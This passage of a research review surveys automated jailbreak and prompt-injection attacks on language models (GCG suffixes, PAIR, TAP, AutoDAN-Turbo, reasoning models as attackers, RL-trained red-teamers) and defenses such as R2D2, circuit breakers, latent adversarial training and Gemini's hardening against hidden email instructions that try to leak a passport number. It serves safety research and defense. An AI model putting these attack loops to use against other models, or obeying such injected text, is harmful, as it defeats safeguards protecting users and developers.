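Transfer proved much less reliable than the 2023 results suggested. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found inconsistent transfer among 13 open models. Even when attacked directly, models trained on people's preferences between answers were very hard to break, while models trained only on example answers were easy to break.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models to study why suffixes transfer between requests. For each model, they computed a "refusal direction", the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests. Suffixes that push the activity strongly away from this direction tend to work on other requests too, and requests whose activity lies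 less far along it to begin with are easier to jailbreak. Similarity of meaning between two requests predicted little about whether a suffix would transfer between them. An attacker can measure this internal activity only on open models.

Recent results are mixed. Using suffixes optimized on Llama 2, Xiao and colleagues reached success rates of 93.2% on Mistral 7B, 7.2% on Gemma 7B and 56.7% on one of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models, so suffixes can still transfer to commercial systems. Prompt injection against agents is harder because the model must take a specific action with the right details. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) hijacked an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-4B in 24.1% of attempts with GCG and 45.2% with a black-box method that uses an attacker model. They attribute GCG's lower rate to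 its unstable search at practical compute budgets. Injections optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

### Human-designed methods in 2026

*Claudini* (2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing 33 published methods with equal compute as a baseline for attack algorithms invented by AI agents. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safeguard classifier from OpenAI. The attacks tried to make it classify requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as safe. The best human-designed method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 held-out requests. (*Claudini* calls this method I-GCG, but it is different from Jia and colleagues' method of the same name.) To complete a jailbreak, an attacker must also get the model behind the classifier to answer.

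The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection. The best human-designed method reached 82% on 50 held-out tasks, after a standard optimization program had tuned its settings. The injected text only had to make the model output one fixed word, which is much easier than causing the actions that Hofer and colleagues required. In both tests the attacker had the weights, so the results are weak evidence about closed commercial systems.

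*Claudini* also ranks the methods on how well they force five open models to produce random tokens. The original GCG came eighth out of 33 entries, with an average loss of 4.43, and the best entry scored 3.23. The blending method of Geisler and colleagues scored 4.44, so its tenfold speed advantage did not appear in this test. Random search without its template did far worse, at 12.33, as did the method of Nurlanov and colleagues, at 13.01. Random targets are unusually hard, and the test removes features that people designed specifically for jailbreaking, so a low rank doesn't mean that a method is bad at jailbreaks. The results do suggest that the gradient is worth computing when the target is hard, and that much of random search's success came from the human-written template.

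Once a person has chosen the request and the settings, GCG produces the suffix without further human input. People chose the target opening, the rule for shortlisting swaps, the templates and the better objectives, and those choices account for most of the gains described above. People also sometimes intervened during the attack. In 2023, one member of Zou's team took the requests on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5 and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each. The attack then worked on nearly all of them.

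Some of the design work was fairly routine, however. When the tuning program in *Claudini* adjusted only the settings of the original GCG, GCG's loss fell from 4.43 to 3.26, almost matching the best untuned descendant. Tuning the descendants as well lowered the best loss to 2.51, so the newer ideas did help. But automated tuning, which requires no understanding of jailbreaks, could have produced a good part of three years' progress.

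## Experiments with language models as attackers

Unlike a gradient search, a person who writes jailbreaks by hand needs only a chat window, and can read a refusal and think of another approach. Since 2022, researchers have tried to automate this work by having one language model write attacks on another.

### Half a million test questions

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, to attack a chatbot built on the same model. Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier estimated the probability that each answer was offensive. The researchers counted offensive answers to any question, including innocent ones, so they were testing for more than jailbreaks.

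In its simplest experiment, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) gave the attacker, Gopher, a one-line prompt that began a list of questions to ask someone, and sampled half a million questions. About 3.7% of them (18,444) drew offensive answers. Adapting the prompt to look for a new kind of failure usually took a few minutes. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attacks from human testers. Those testers were trying to provoke harmful answers, though, while most of Gopher's questions were small talk.

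Perez and colleagues then used the questions that had drawn offensive answers to generate more. One method put earlier questions into the prompt as examples, strongly favoring the successful ones. A question whose answer scored 0.9 for offensiveness was about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one whose answer scored 0.1. They also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and reward. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the answer was offensive, so it rose steeply as r approached 1. This attacker drew offensive answers more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because it had converged on variations of one hypothetical question.

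When training was allowed to change the attacker less, it produced more varied questions. These were about as varied, and about as likely to draw offensive answers, as questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. The human and model questions seem to have exposed different weaknesses. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the reinforcement-learning attackers and 2.3% for the simple prompt.

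### From a loop to a tree

PAIR is an attack loop that tries to make a target model answer a specific forbidden request, and it often needs fewer than 20 queries. In the version that Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) describe in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, the attacker is Mixtral, an open model. It receives the forbidden request and instructions that people wrote, then proposes a prompt. The program sends the prompt to the target, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If not, the attacker receives its prompt, the answer and the judge's score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. Each prompt starts a new conversation, so the target has no record of the failed attempts.

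Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these exchanges for each request, each with up to three rounds, for a maximum of 90 queries. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against Vicuna 13B, 73% against Google's Gemini Pro, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 7B and none against Claude 2.1. Successful jailbreaks of GPT-4 took 24 queries on average. On Vicuna, a jailbreak took 34 seconds and cost about three cents, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a data-center chip. PAIR's attacks are also ordinary prose, so a filter for unnatural text cut its success on Vicuna only from 88% to 81%, compared with a drop from 56% to 3% for GCG.

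The feedback may matter less than PAIR's design suggests, and a good part of its success seems to come from starting 30 separate exchanges. PAIR found most of its jailbreaks in the first or second round of an exchange. When Chao and colleagues let exchanges run past 50 rounds, the attacker got stuck repeating itself, so they chose many short exchanges over a few long ones.

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned the loop into a tree. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), keeps up to ten promising prompts at a time and repeats these steps for up to ten rounds:

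1. The attacker writes four variations of each saved prompt.
2. An evaluator model discards variations that no longer ask for the forbidden content, before the target sees them.
3. The program sends the remaining variations to the target, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. Otherwise, the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

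Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on 50 requests, using Vicuna 13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge for both. The table gives the share of requests on which each method succeeded, with the average number of queries per request in brackets.

| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 94% (14.7) | 98% (11.8) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) |
| GPT-4 | 60% (39.6) | 90% (28.8) |
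| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% (47.1) | 84% (22.5) |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40.3) | 94% (16.2) |
| Gemini Pro | 81% (11.3) | 96% (12.4) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55.0) | 60% (116.2) |

Branching contributed more to TAP's success than the off-topic check did. Without branching, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though the search was repeated 40 times and a success in any run counted. Without the off-topic check, success was 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55.4. Off-topic prompts use up queries and can also crowd useful prompts out of the ten places. TAP and PAIR used the same attacker model, so TAP's lead came from a better search, which people designed.

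### A library of strategies

PAIR and TAP start from scratch on each new request, while the system in *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reuses what worked before. The attacker model first tries 50 requests without guidance. A second model then compares pairs of attempts in which one scored higher than the other, and writes a name and a short definition for the strategy that made the difference. The paper defines a strategy as added text that raises the score.

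The program files each strategy under an embedding of the target's answer to the weaker attempt. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. When a target later gives a similar answer, the program looks up the strategies that helped last time. If one of them raised the score by more than five points, the program instructs the attacker to use it. If the best gains were between two and five points, it suggests combining several strategies. If the gains were smaller, it instructs the attacker to avoid those strategies and try something new.

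The system built its library in five passes through the 400 requests of HarmBench, a public test set. It could make up to 150 attempts per request in each pass, or as many as 300,000 in total before the final test. The finished library contained 56 or 73 strategies, depending on the attacker model. The library was fixed for the final test, in which the stronger version succeeded on 88.5% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and averaged 57.7% across eight target models. TAP averaged 26.0% and PAIR 22.8% with the same total number of attempts.

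The final test used the same 400 requests as the learning phase, which would normally be a serious problem, but what the system learned was fairly general. Success fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets, and a library of 21 strategies that the system built with Llama 2 7B also worked for other attacker models and on other targets. The system still almost always failed against Claude 2.1, where a version with a smaller attacker model succeeded on 1.6% of requests.

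AutoDAN-Turbo comes closer to inventing attacks than PAIR or TAP, since nobody gave it a list of strategies. It is hard to say how much it invented, because the attacker model's training text probably included many descriptions of human jailbreaks, and the strategy that Liu and colleagues showcased combines two familiar kinds of persuasion. Human strategies also still helped, as adding seven from academic papers raised success on GPT-4 Turbo from 88.5% to 93.4%.

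Liu and colleagues also reran TAP on the version of GPT-4 Turbo that Mehrotra and colleagues had used. TAP succeeded on 35.8% of requests, compared with 84% in the original experiment. The rerun used different requests and a different judge, and these changes, perhaps along with differences in setup, lowered the success rate by 48 points, more than TAP's 40-point lead over PAIR on that model.

### Reasoning models against nine targets

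A reasoning model works through a problem in a draft before it answers. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested whether such models could plan and carry out a jailbreak without an external search program. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received a forbidden request and instructions, then held a ten-turn conversation with the target, choosing each message itself. Unlike in PAIR, the target's context included the whole conversation, so an attacker could build up to a request gradually.

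The four attackers sent a total of 25,200 messages to nine targets, covering 70 requests in categories such as cybercrime, poisons and weapons. Three judge models scored each answer from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

The headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests (68 of 70) that received the top score in at least one of 36 pairings of an attacker with a target. It is not the probability that one of these attackers jailbreaks a given model. If every conversation had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 9.4% would be enough to produce the headline figure (1 − 0.906^36 ≈ 0.97), though the real chances vary widely from pairing to pairing.

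Counting by target is more informative. These figures still give the attackers some help, because a request counts if any of the four succeeded.

| Target | Requests with a top score, out of 70 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 2.86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.86% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 34.29% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 61.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90.00% |

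The other two targets were Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to only two requests in 280 conversations. For the targets as a group, the rate is much lower when each answer is counted separately. Top scores made up 7.89% of answers about cybercrime, the highest share of any category, and 2.31% of answers about drugs, the lowest. This count understates the attackers' success, because the early turns of a conversation are often deliberately harmless.

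The attackers' results varied almost as much as the targets'. DeepSeek-R1 got a top score from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87.14%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.43% and Qwen3 235B on only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini tended to stop once they had succeeded, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. DeepSeek-R1 stopped partly because its own safety training led it to withdraw.

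Hagendorff and colleagues attribute the results to reasoning ability and describe a possible "alignment regression", in which each generation of models becomes better at breaking other models' safeguards. As a control, they gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Only four of the 900 answers it drew received the top score, and the average score was 0.885. But Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, averaged only 0.55. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the control used a random subset of the requests. Even so, reasoning was clearly not enough to make Qwen3 an effective attacker, and one weak non-reasoning attacker is little evidence that reasoning is necessary.

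The attackers worked without supervision once a conversation had begun, but they followed instructions that Hagendorff and colleagues had refined through extensive testing. The instructions explained how to handle refusals and suggested persuasive strategies. Attackers given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear able to succeed. The attackers mostly used the strategies in the instructions, with "little additional creativity".

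A simple defense also worked well. The researchers added a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if the conversation had been moving toward harm. In a test on ten requests with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 messages led to a top score, and the average score fell from 1.844 to 0.855. The researchers did not measure how many harmless requests the reminder would block, and nobody redesigned the attack to get around it.

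### Rewards for trained attackers

PAIR, TAP and the reasoning-model experiment use existing models as attackers without further training. Training an attacker with reinforcement learning takes more compute at the start, but it may make even a small model effective. However, the attacker can collapse into repeating one successful attack, as Perez and colleagues saw.

The reward favors repeating the most successful attack. In a hypothetical case where attack A works 90% of the time and attack B works 80%, an attacker that always uses A earns 0.9 per try on average, and any use of B lowers that average. A developer who wants to fix both weaknesses would therefore learn only about A.

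Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, changed the reward so that variety pays. Their attacker π writes an attack x, the target gives an answer y, and training tries to

maximize the average of [ R(y) − β × KL(π, π₀) − λ × log π(x) + N(x) ].

R(y) is the judge's score for the answer. KL(π, π₀) measures how far the attacker's writing has moved from the original model π₀'s, and subtracting it keeps the attacks close to normal language. The term with log π(x) rewards the attacker for text it was unlikely to write, which encourages randomness. N(x) is a novelty bonus, which is larger when the attack differs from earlier ones in wording and meaning. The numbers β and λ set how much each term counts.

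Suppose the novelty bonus in the invented example is 0.3 times the share of recent attempts that used the other attack. If the attacker has been using only A, the reward for using A again is 0.9, but the reward for B is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so training shifts the attacker toward B. The rewards are equal when A makes up two-thirds of attempts, since 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.8 + 0.2. The attacker settles on a mixture of the two attacks, and the developer sees both weaknesses.

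Simpler remedies worked less well than the novelty bonus. A stronger KL penalty gave more variety but fewer successes, and more random sampling helped only somewhat. The bonus uses a record of past attempts, whereas an attacker that relies on randomness alone can keep returning to the same few attacks. Hong and colleagues found that the bonus made attacks much more varied without lowering the success rate, and even raised it on models that follow instructions. The bonus's weight needs tuning, however, because the attacker can otherwise favor novelty over success.

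Their most striking result was against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had given no toxic answers on a standard test. An attacker with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that drew answers the classifier labeled toxic. But the classifier seems to have mislabeled the examples in the main text. It gave a 94% probability of toxicity to an answer in which Llama politely explains that the user is a language model and so can't become a doctor. The attacker had at least partly learned to draw out odd answers that the classifier would mislabel, and the novelty bonus would have encouraged it to find many different ones.

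OpenAI tried to make the reward more specific. Its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) summarizes the method of a research paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A capable model first generates many goals, such as getting advice on how to steal a car. Researchers then train a separate attacker for each one. Part of the reward comes from general moderation models and part from rules written for the particular goal, so an attack earns little if it succeeds only on an easier topic than the one assigned. In the multi-step training, the attacker also earns a bonus for attempts that differ from its past ones. According to OpenAI, earlier automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that failed, and the combined reward is meant to avoid both problems.

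By 2025, very small models could jailbreak much larger ones. Peng and colleagues describe "investigator agents", which researchers train with reinforcement learning to find inputs that produce a chosen behavior in a target model. Agents with one billion parameters succeeded using strategies that people could read and understand. A model of that size can run on an ordinary computer, so the main expense is training it. Researchers have also begun to combine this training with tree search, as in *TRAP* (2026).

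### How much human labor the attackers save

Using language models as attackers most clearly reduces the work that each additional attack takes. Once PAIR is running, another jailbreak of a weak model costs a few cents and takes no human time. People instead design the loop, the instructions and the judge, which they do once and can then reuse on thousands of requests. This design still affects the results a great deal. When Chao and colleagues removed the example attacks from PAIR's instructions, its success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%.

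None of these experiments timed skilled people and an automated attacker on the same task, so they can't show how much time automation saves. The human baselines they include are also weak. Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with ten popular jailbreak templates from a public website. On GPT-4, the templates had an average success rate of 3%, compared with 48% for PAIR. Each template was a fixed text, while PAIR had up to 90 tries at each request and could tailor every one. Chao and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was not necessarily fair, but for a different reason, which was that they had picked the most successful templates.

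HarmBench's human baseline is weaker still. In the results that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a set of human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 2.6% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, while requests sent without a jailbreak succeeded 9.3% of the time. Well-known public jailbreaks had apparently become counterproductive on that model. Beating them is little evidence that an automated attacker can match an expert who studies the target and adapts.

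Many of the success rates also depend on a judge that both guides and scores the attack. TAP stops as soon as GPT-4 gives a score of 10, and Mehrotra and colleagues' main results count that score as success. They also checked answers by hand and report similar results. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with human experts on 100 answers. GPT-4's verdicts matched the experts' most often, but it misclassified 16% of failures as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, because it misclassified only 7%, although it missed 47% of real jailbreaks. PAIR's reported success rates could therefore be too low.

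A response that violates policy may still be of little use to an attacker. AutoDAN-Turbo's average StrongREJECT score over its eight targets was only 0.25 out of 1. If every failed attempt scored zero, the 57.7% that counted as successes averaged about 0.43. Hagendorff and colleagues checked their judges against their own ratings of 100 answers and found close agreement, but they could not confirm that the dangerous instructions were accurate.

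The target models also become outdated quickly. *AB jailbreaking*, a hybrid method from 2026 that combines an attacker model with a search for suffixes, reports an average success rate of 93% on five models with about seven billion parameters each, including Llama 2 and Vicuna. Those models were about three years old. The 93% figure counts a request as broken if any of several versions of the attack works. The average success rate of a single version was 55.7%. Claude 4 Sonnet, the strongest target in the reasoning-model experiment, dates from May 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced it several times.

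## Experiments in training models on generated attacks

A developer with an automated attacker can train a model on the attacks it finds. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI included attacks from its automated red-teamer in GPT-5.6's training. Such training nearly always helps against the attacks in the training set, but its effect on other kinds of attack and the resulting loss of usefulness vary much more. A single average attack success rate can hide both.

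### R2D2 and its pool of attacks

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a method that trains a model against the gradient-based search GCG. Earlier researchers had trained on a fixed list of attacks, with disappointing results. Making fresh attacks throughout training was too slow, because each one took about 20 minutes of chip time for a model with seven billion parameters.

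R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attack strings and improves them a little at a time as the model changes. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program picks eight strings from the pool at random.
2. It runs five rounds of GCG on each string against the current model.
3. It adjusts the model to resist the eight updated strings, and also trains it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

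After every 50 steps, the program resets 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied. The adjustment in step 3 uses two losses. If x is the attack and t is the opening the attacker wants, they are

away = −log(1 − p(t | x))

toward = −log p(refusal | x).

The away loss is 0.69 when the opening has a probability of 50% and only 0.01 when the probability is 1%, so it nearly disappears once the attack fails. The toward loss keeps pushing the model until it gives a fixed refusal almost every time.

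The 500 steps took 16 hours on eight chips, or 128 chip-hours. Making eight strings from scratch for each step, 4,000 in all, would have taken about 1,300 chip-hours.

GCG, the attack used in training, succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2 and 31.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. R2D2 also resisted every other attack better than a similar model without this training, but the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a language model writes the prompts. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, R2D2 scored 6.0 and the standard chat version of the same base model scored 6.5.

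### Perturbing internal activations

Many differently worded attacks may push a model into similar internal states. If so, a developer could train against those states directly and protect the model from attacks nobody has written yet. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They suspected that ordinary fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, which would explain why new wordings keep eliciting them.

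Their method splits the model in two. The early layers, f, turn a request x into activations, the numbers a model computes internally. The later layers, g, turn the activations into an answer. An optimizer looks for a small change δ to the activations that makes a harmful answer likely:

min over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer).

Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that it refuses even with that change in place:

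min over θ of the average of L(g(f(x) + δ), refusal).

The researchers changed the activations at four layers at once. Gradients guide this search well because activations, unlike text, vary continuously. The limit ε also bounds the set of attacks, as in adversarial training for images. But nobody knows which text attacks correspond to changes smaller than ε, so a model that resists all of those changes is not guaranteed to resist any particular prompt.

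On Llama 2 7B, a version that also perturbed the model's input vectors used far less compute than R2D2. It needed about nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. The difference in chip-hours was smaller, at about 36-fold. The version matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure.

No text attack appears in this training, so every text attack is a new kind. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. But a control model that received only refusal training, with no perturbations, already brought GCG down to 3.9% and prefilling to 13.5%. The perturbations made more difference to PAIR, which succeeded 14.3% of the time against the control. (All these rates may be too high, since the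 researchers found that the automated judge sometimes counted many failures as successes.)

The training seemed to make the model only slightly less useful. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models without an attacker in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They argued that a model needs the same internal state to produce a harmful answer, whichever attack caused it. A developer would then need examples of harmful outputs, which are easier to list than all the inputs that might lead to them.

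The training compares the model's activations with those of a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text, it minimizes

max(0, cos(original activations, new activations)).

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, at which point the loss is also zero. On harmless text, a second loss keeps the new activations close to the originals. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful-text loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally. When the trained model starts to write something harmful, its processing breaks down and the output usually becomes useless.

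Zou and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B alongside R2D2, which uses the same base model. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Standard chat model | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP, with prompts made on another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

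R2D2 is slightly better against GCG, the attack it trained on, and much worse against the other three. GCG's success rate is 81 points lower against R2D2 than against the standard model, but PAIR's is only about 10 points lower.

Circuit breakers barely changed scores on standard tests of ability, but they made models refuse harmless requests more often. In a sample of harmless conversations with real users, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

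The results support the idea that training on internal states generalizes better across attacks, but Zou and colleagues chose the method's settings using ready-made attacks from HarmBench, so the attacks in the final test weren't entirely new to the developers. The method also has to generalize across kinds of harm. When the researchers trained on one category of harmful output and tested on others, protection depended largely on how similar the categories were, and training on cybercrime alone carried over less well than training on broader categories. Within about a month, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against circuit-breaker models with an attack on their input vectors.

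### Hardening Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied adversarial training to Gemini, a commercial model (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025). In the main tests, an attacker hides text in an email or a calendar invitation. When a user asks Gemini for a summary, the hidden text is meant to make Gemini send the user's passport number to the attacker. The same text has to work across hundreds of conversations.

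The team automated three attacks. One was a version of TAP with a new score that measured how close Gemini's output came to the exact command the attacker wanted. In Actor-Critic, one model proposed the hidden text and another suggested improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini would comply. Beam Search added random tokens and kept those that raised this probability. A text that was highly successful against Gemini 2.0 without defenses cost less than $10 to make.

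To build the training data, the team had a language model turn successful attacks into thousands of variations. They got safe answers by adding a warning to Gemini's prompt, and kept only those in which Gemini ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. The training covered the email tool but not the calendar tool.

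The team first tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0, using tools that were not in the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team then reran the attacks, optimizing them against Gemini 2.5.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
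| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which is the average drop in percentage points across the six pairs. Without the Beam Search attack, the average drop is about 29 points. An attacker would use TAP, which still worked more than half the time on email and almost always on the calendar. On the calendar, TAP needed half as many queries as it had against Gemini 2.0.

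These tests can't measure resistance to new kinds of attack, because the team used the same attack algorithms in training and testing. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and call any protection against unknown attacks "unquantifiable". The comparison also can't separate the effect of the training from the effects of other changes between the two versions. The team thinks Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably made the improvement against TAP and Actor-Critic smaller, since a model that follows instructions better can be easier to hijack.

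The researchers saw no noticeable loss of usefulness from the training, and Gemini 2.5 matched other top models on a public leaderboard, though a small loss could easily fail to show up in a leaderboard score. In the calendar test, adding a warning to the prompt helped more than the training did. With the warning, TAP's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. But such a warning may also stop Gemini from sharing private information when the user wants it to.

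### Training on more varied attacks

Newer work suggests that the earlier methods covered too narrow a range of attacks. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested hardened versions of Llama 3 8B with an attack called inpainting, which uses a diffusion language model because such a model can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. The attacker supplies a harmful answer, and the model writes prompts that could plausibly precede it. The table includes MixAT, which trains on both text attacks and continuous perturbations. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that each model answered.

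| Version of Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Inpainting | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 30% | 98% | 66.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 92% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 8% | 8% | 32% | 46.4% |

Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers did almost nothing against inpainting. The last column also shows a cost that Sheshadri and colleagues' easier set of harmless requests had missed. (Circuit breakers look better there partly because their training included the same test questions.)

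The new method does best against inpainting, but its training included inpainting prompts, 16 for each forbidden request, as well as continuous perturbations. The 32% therefore measures resistance to a known kind of attack on new requests. When Hu and colleagues left out the perturbations, inpainting succeeded only 23% of the time, but an attack that tries many random alterations of a request succeeded 88% of the time, up from zero with the perturbations. Each part of the training seems to have protected mainly against its own kind of attack.

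Latent training may also lack variety. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that earlier versions keep pushing the model toward the same sort of harmful answer. Their version trains on several perturbations at once and optimizes them to change the model's behavior in different ways.

The clearest evidence that variety matters comes from prompt injection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compared two attacker models trained with reinforcement learning. During the attackers' training, one succeeded 68.75% of the time against an undefended Qwen3-4B, and the other 33.39%. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each attacker's successful attacks. The copy trained on the stronger attacker's successes was more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. The best of three such attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against it, compared with 27.5%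 against the other copy.

He and colleagues attribute this partly to the attacker repeating itself, as Perez and colleagues' trained attacker did, so that the defender learns to resist only one trick. Both attackers had mechanisms to encourage variety, but these worked on the text's wording or randomness and didn't prevent the repetition. PIPETTE instead breaks successful attacks down into reusable components and gives the attacker a bonus for a success that the known components can't explain.

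Models trained on the resulting attacks had near-zero failure rates on static tests. Attacks optimized against the finished models succeeded 0% to 10% of the time on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. The models did almost as well on harmless tasks as they had before this training. However, PIPETTE also changed how the defender learns from the attacks, so the variety of the attacks may not fully explain these results. An attacker's success rate is the easiest thing for a developer to optimize automatically, but in this comparison optimizing it produced the worse training data.

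### The limits of a train-then-test design

In all these experiments, the researchers finished training the model before testing it against attacks. The conclusions they can draw about generalization depend on what they left out of training. Shi and colleagues left out a tool, and Hu and colleagues left out the requests. Neither experiment tests whether the model can resist a new method of attack.

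Some researchers have held whole families of attack out of training. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), training on four families cut the success rate of familiar text injections from 20.0% to 0.4%. The rate fell from 33.4% to 3.4% for new families built from similar sentences, but only from 25.4% to 20.2% for a group that used Unicode tricks or floods of text. Testing only the new families built from similar sentences would have made the training appear to generalize very well.

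Models also fail against attack strategies they were trained on. *ToolHazard* (2026) compares a model trained on three injection strategies with one trained on six. Attacks using the three strategies that only the second model was trained on succeeded 25.5% of the time against it, barely less than the 26.9% against the first.

A stronger attacker can also reduce the gains. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) describes web agents trained against attackers that were also learning. Against a frontier model, the trained agents completed about 31% of their tasks, up from 23% before training. With no attacker, the untrained agent completed 75%.

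Static tests can rank defenses in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one. Output training matches the model's output on the two requests, and activation training matches its internal activations just before the answer. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, ready-made prompt injections from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against output training and 29.6% against activation training. But on a different benchmark, an attacker trained against each finished model succeeded 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against activation training.

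In the jailbreak tests, about 100 attacks written with PAIR or a similar attacker model were enough training data for each of five models. Attackers trained with reinforcement learning succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the undefended models, but almost never on three of the five models after activation training. The training lowered MMLU scores by a few points. This is good evidence that a defense trained on a small, fixed set of attacks can generalize to an attacker that adapts.

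Even then, the result depends on how well the attacker searches. The 0% to 10% success rate that He and colleagues report is for particular search programs, which may use hundreds of queries per task.

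## Experiments with classifiers trained on generated data

A developer can also leave the model as it is and train a separate safeguard classifier to screen its conversations. Researchers at Anthropic turned to classifiers after training a model on successful attacks and finding that the protection didn't carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. A classifier needs a very large number of examples, and Anthropic has language models write most of them.

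### From written rules to a trained classifier

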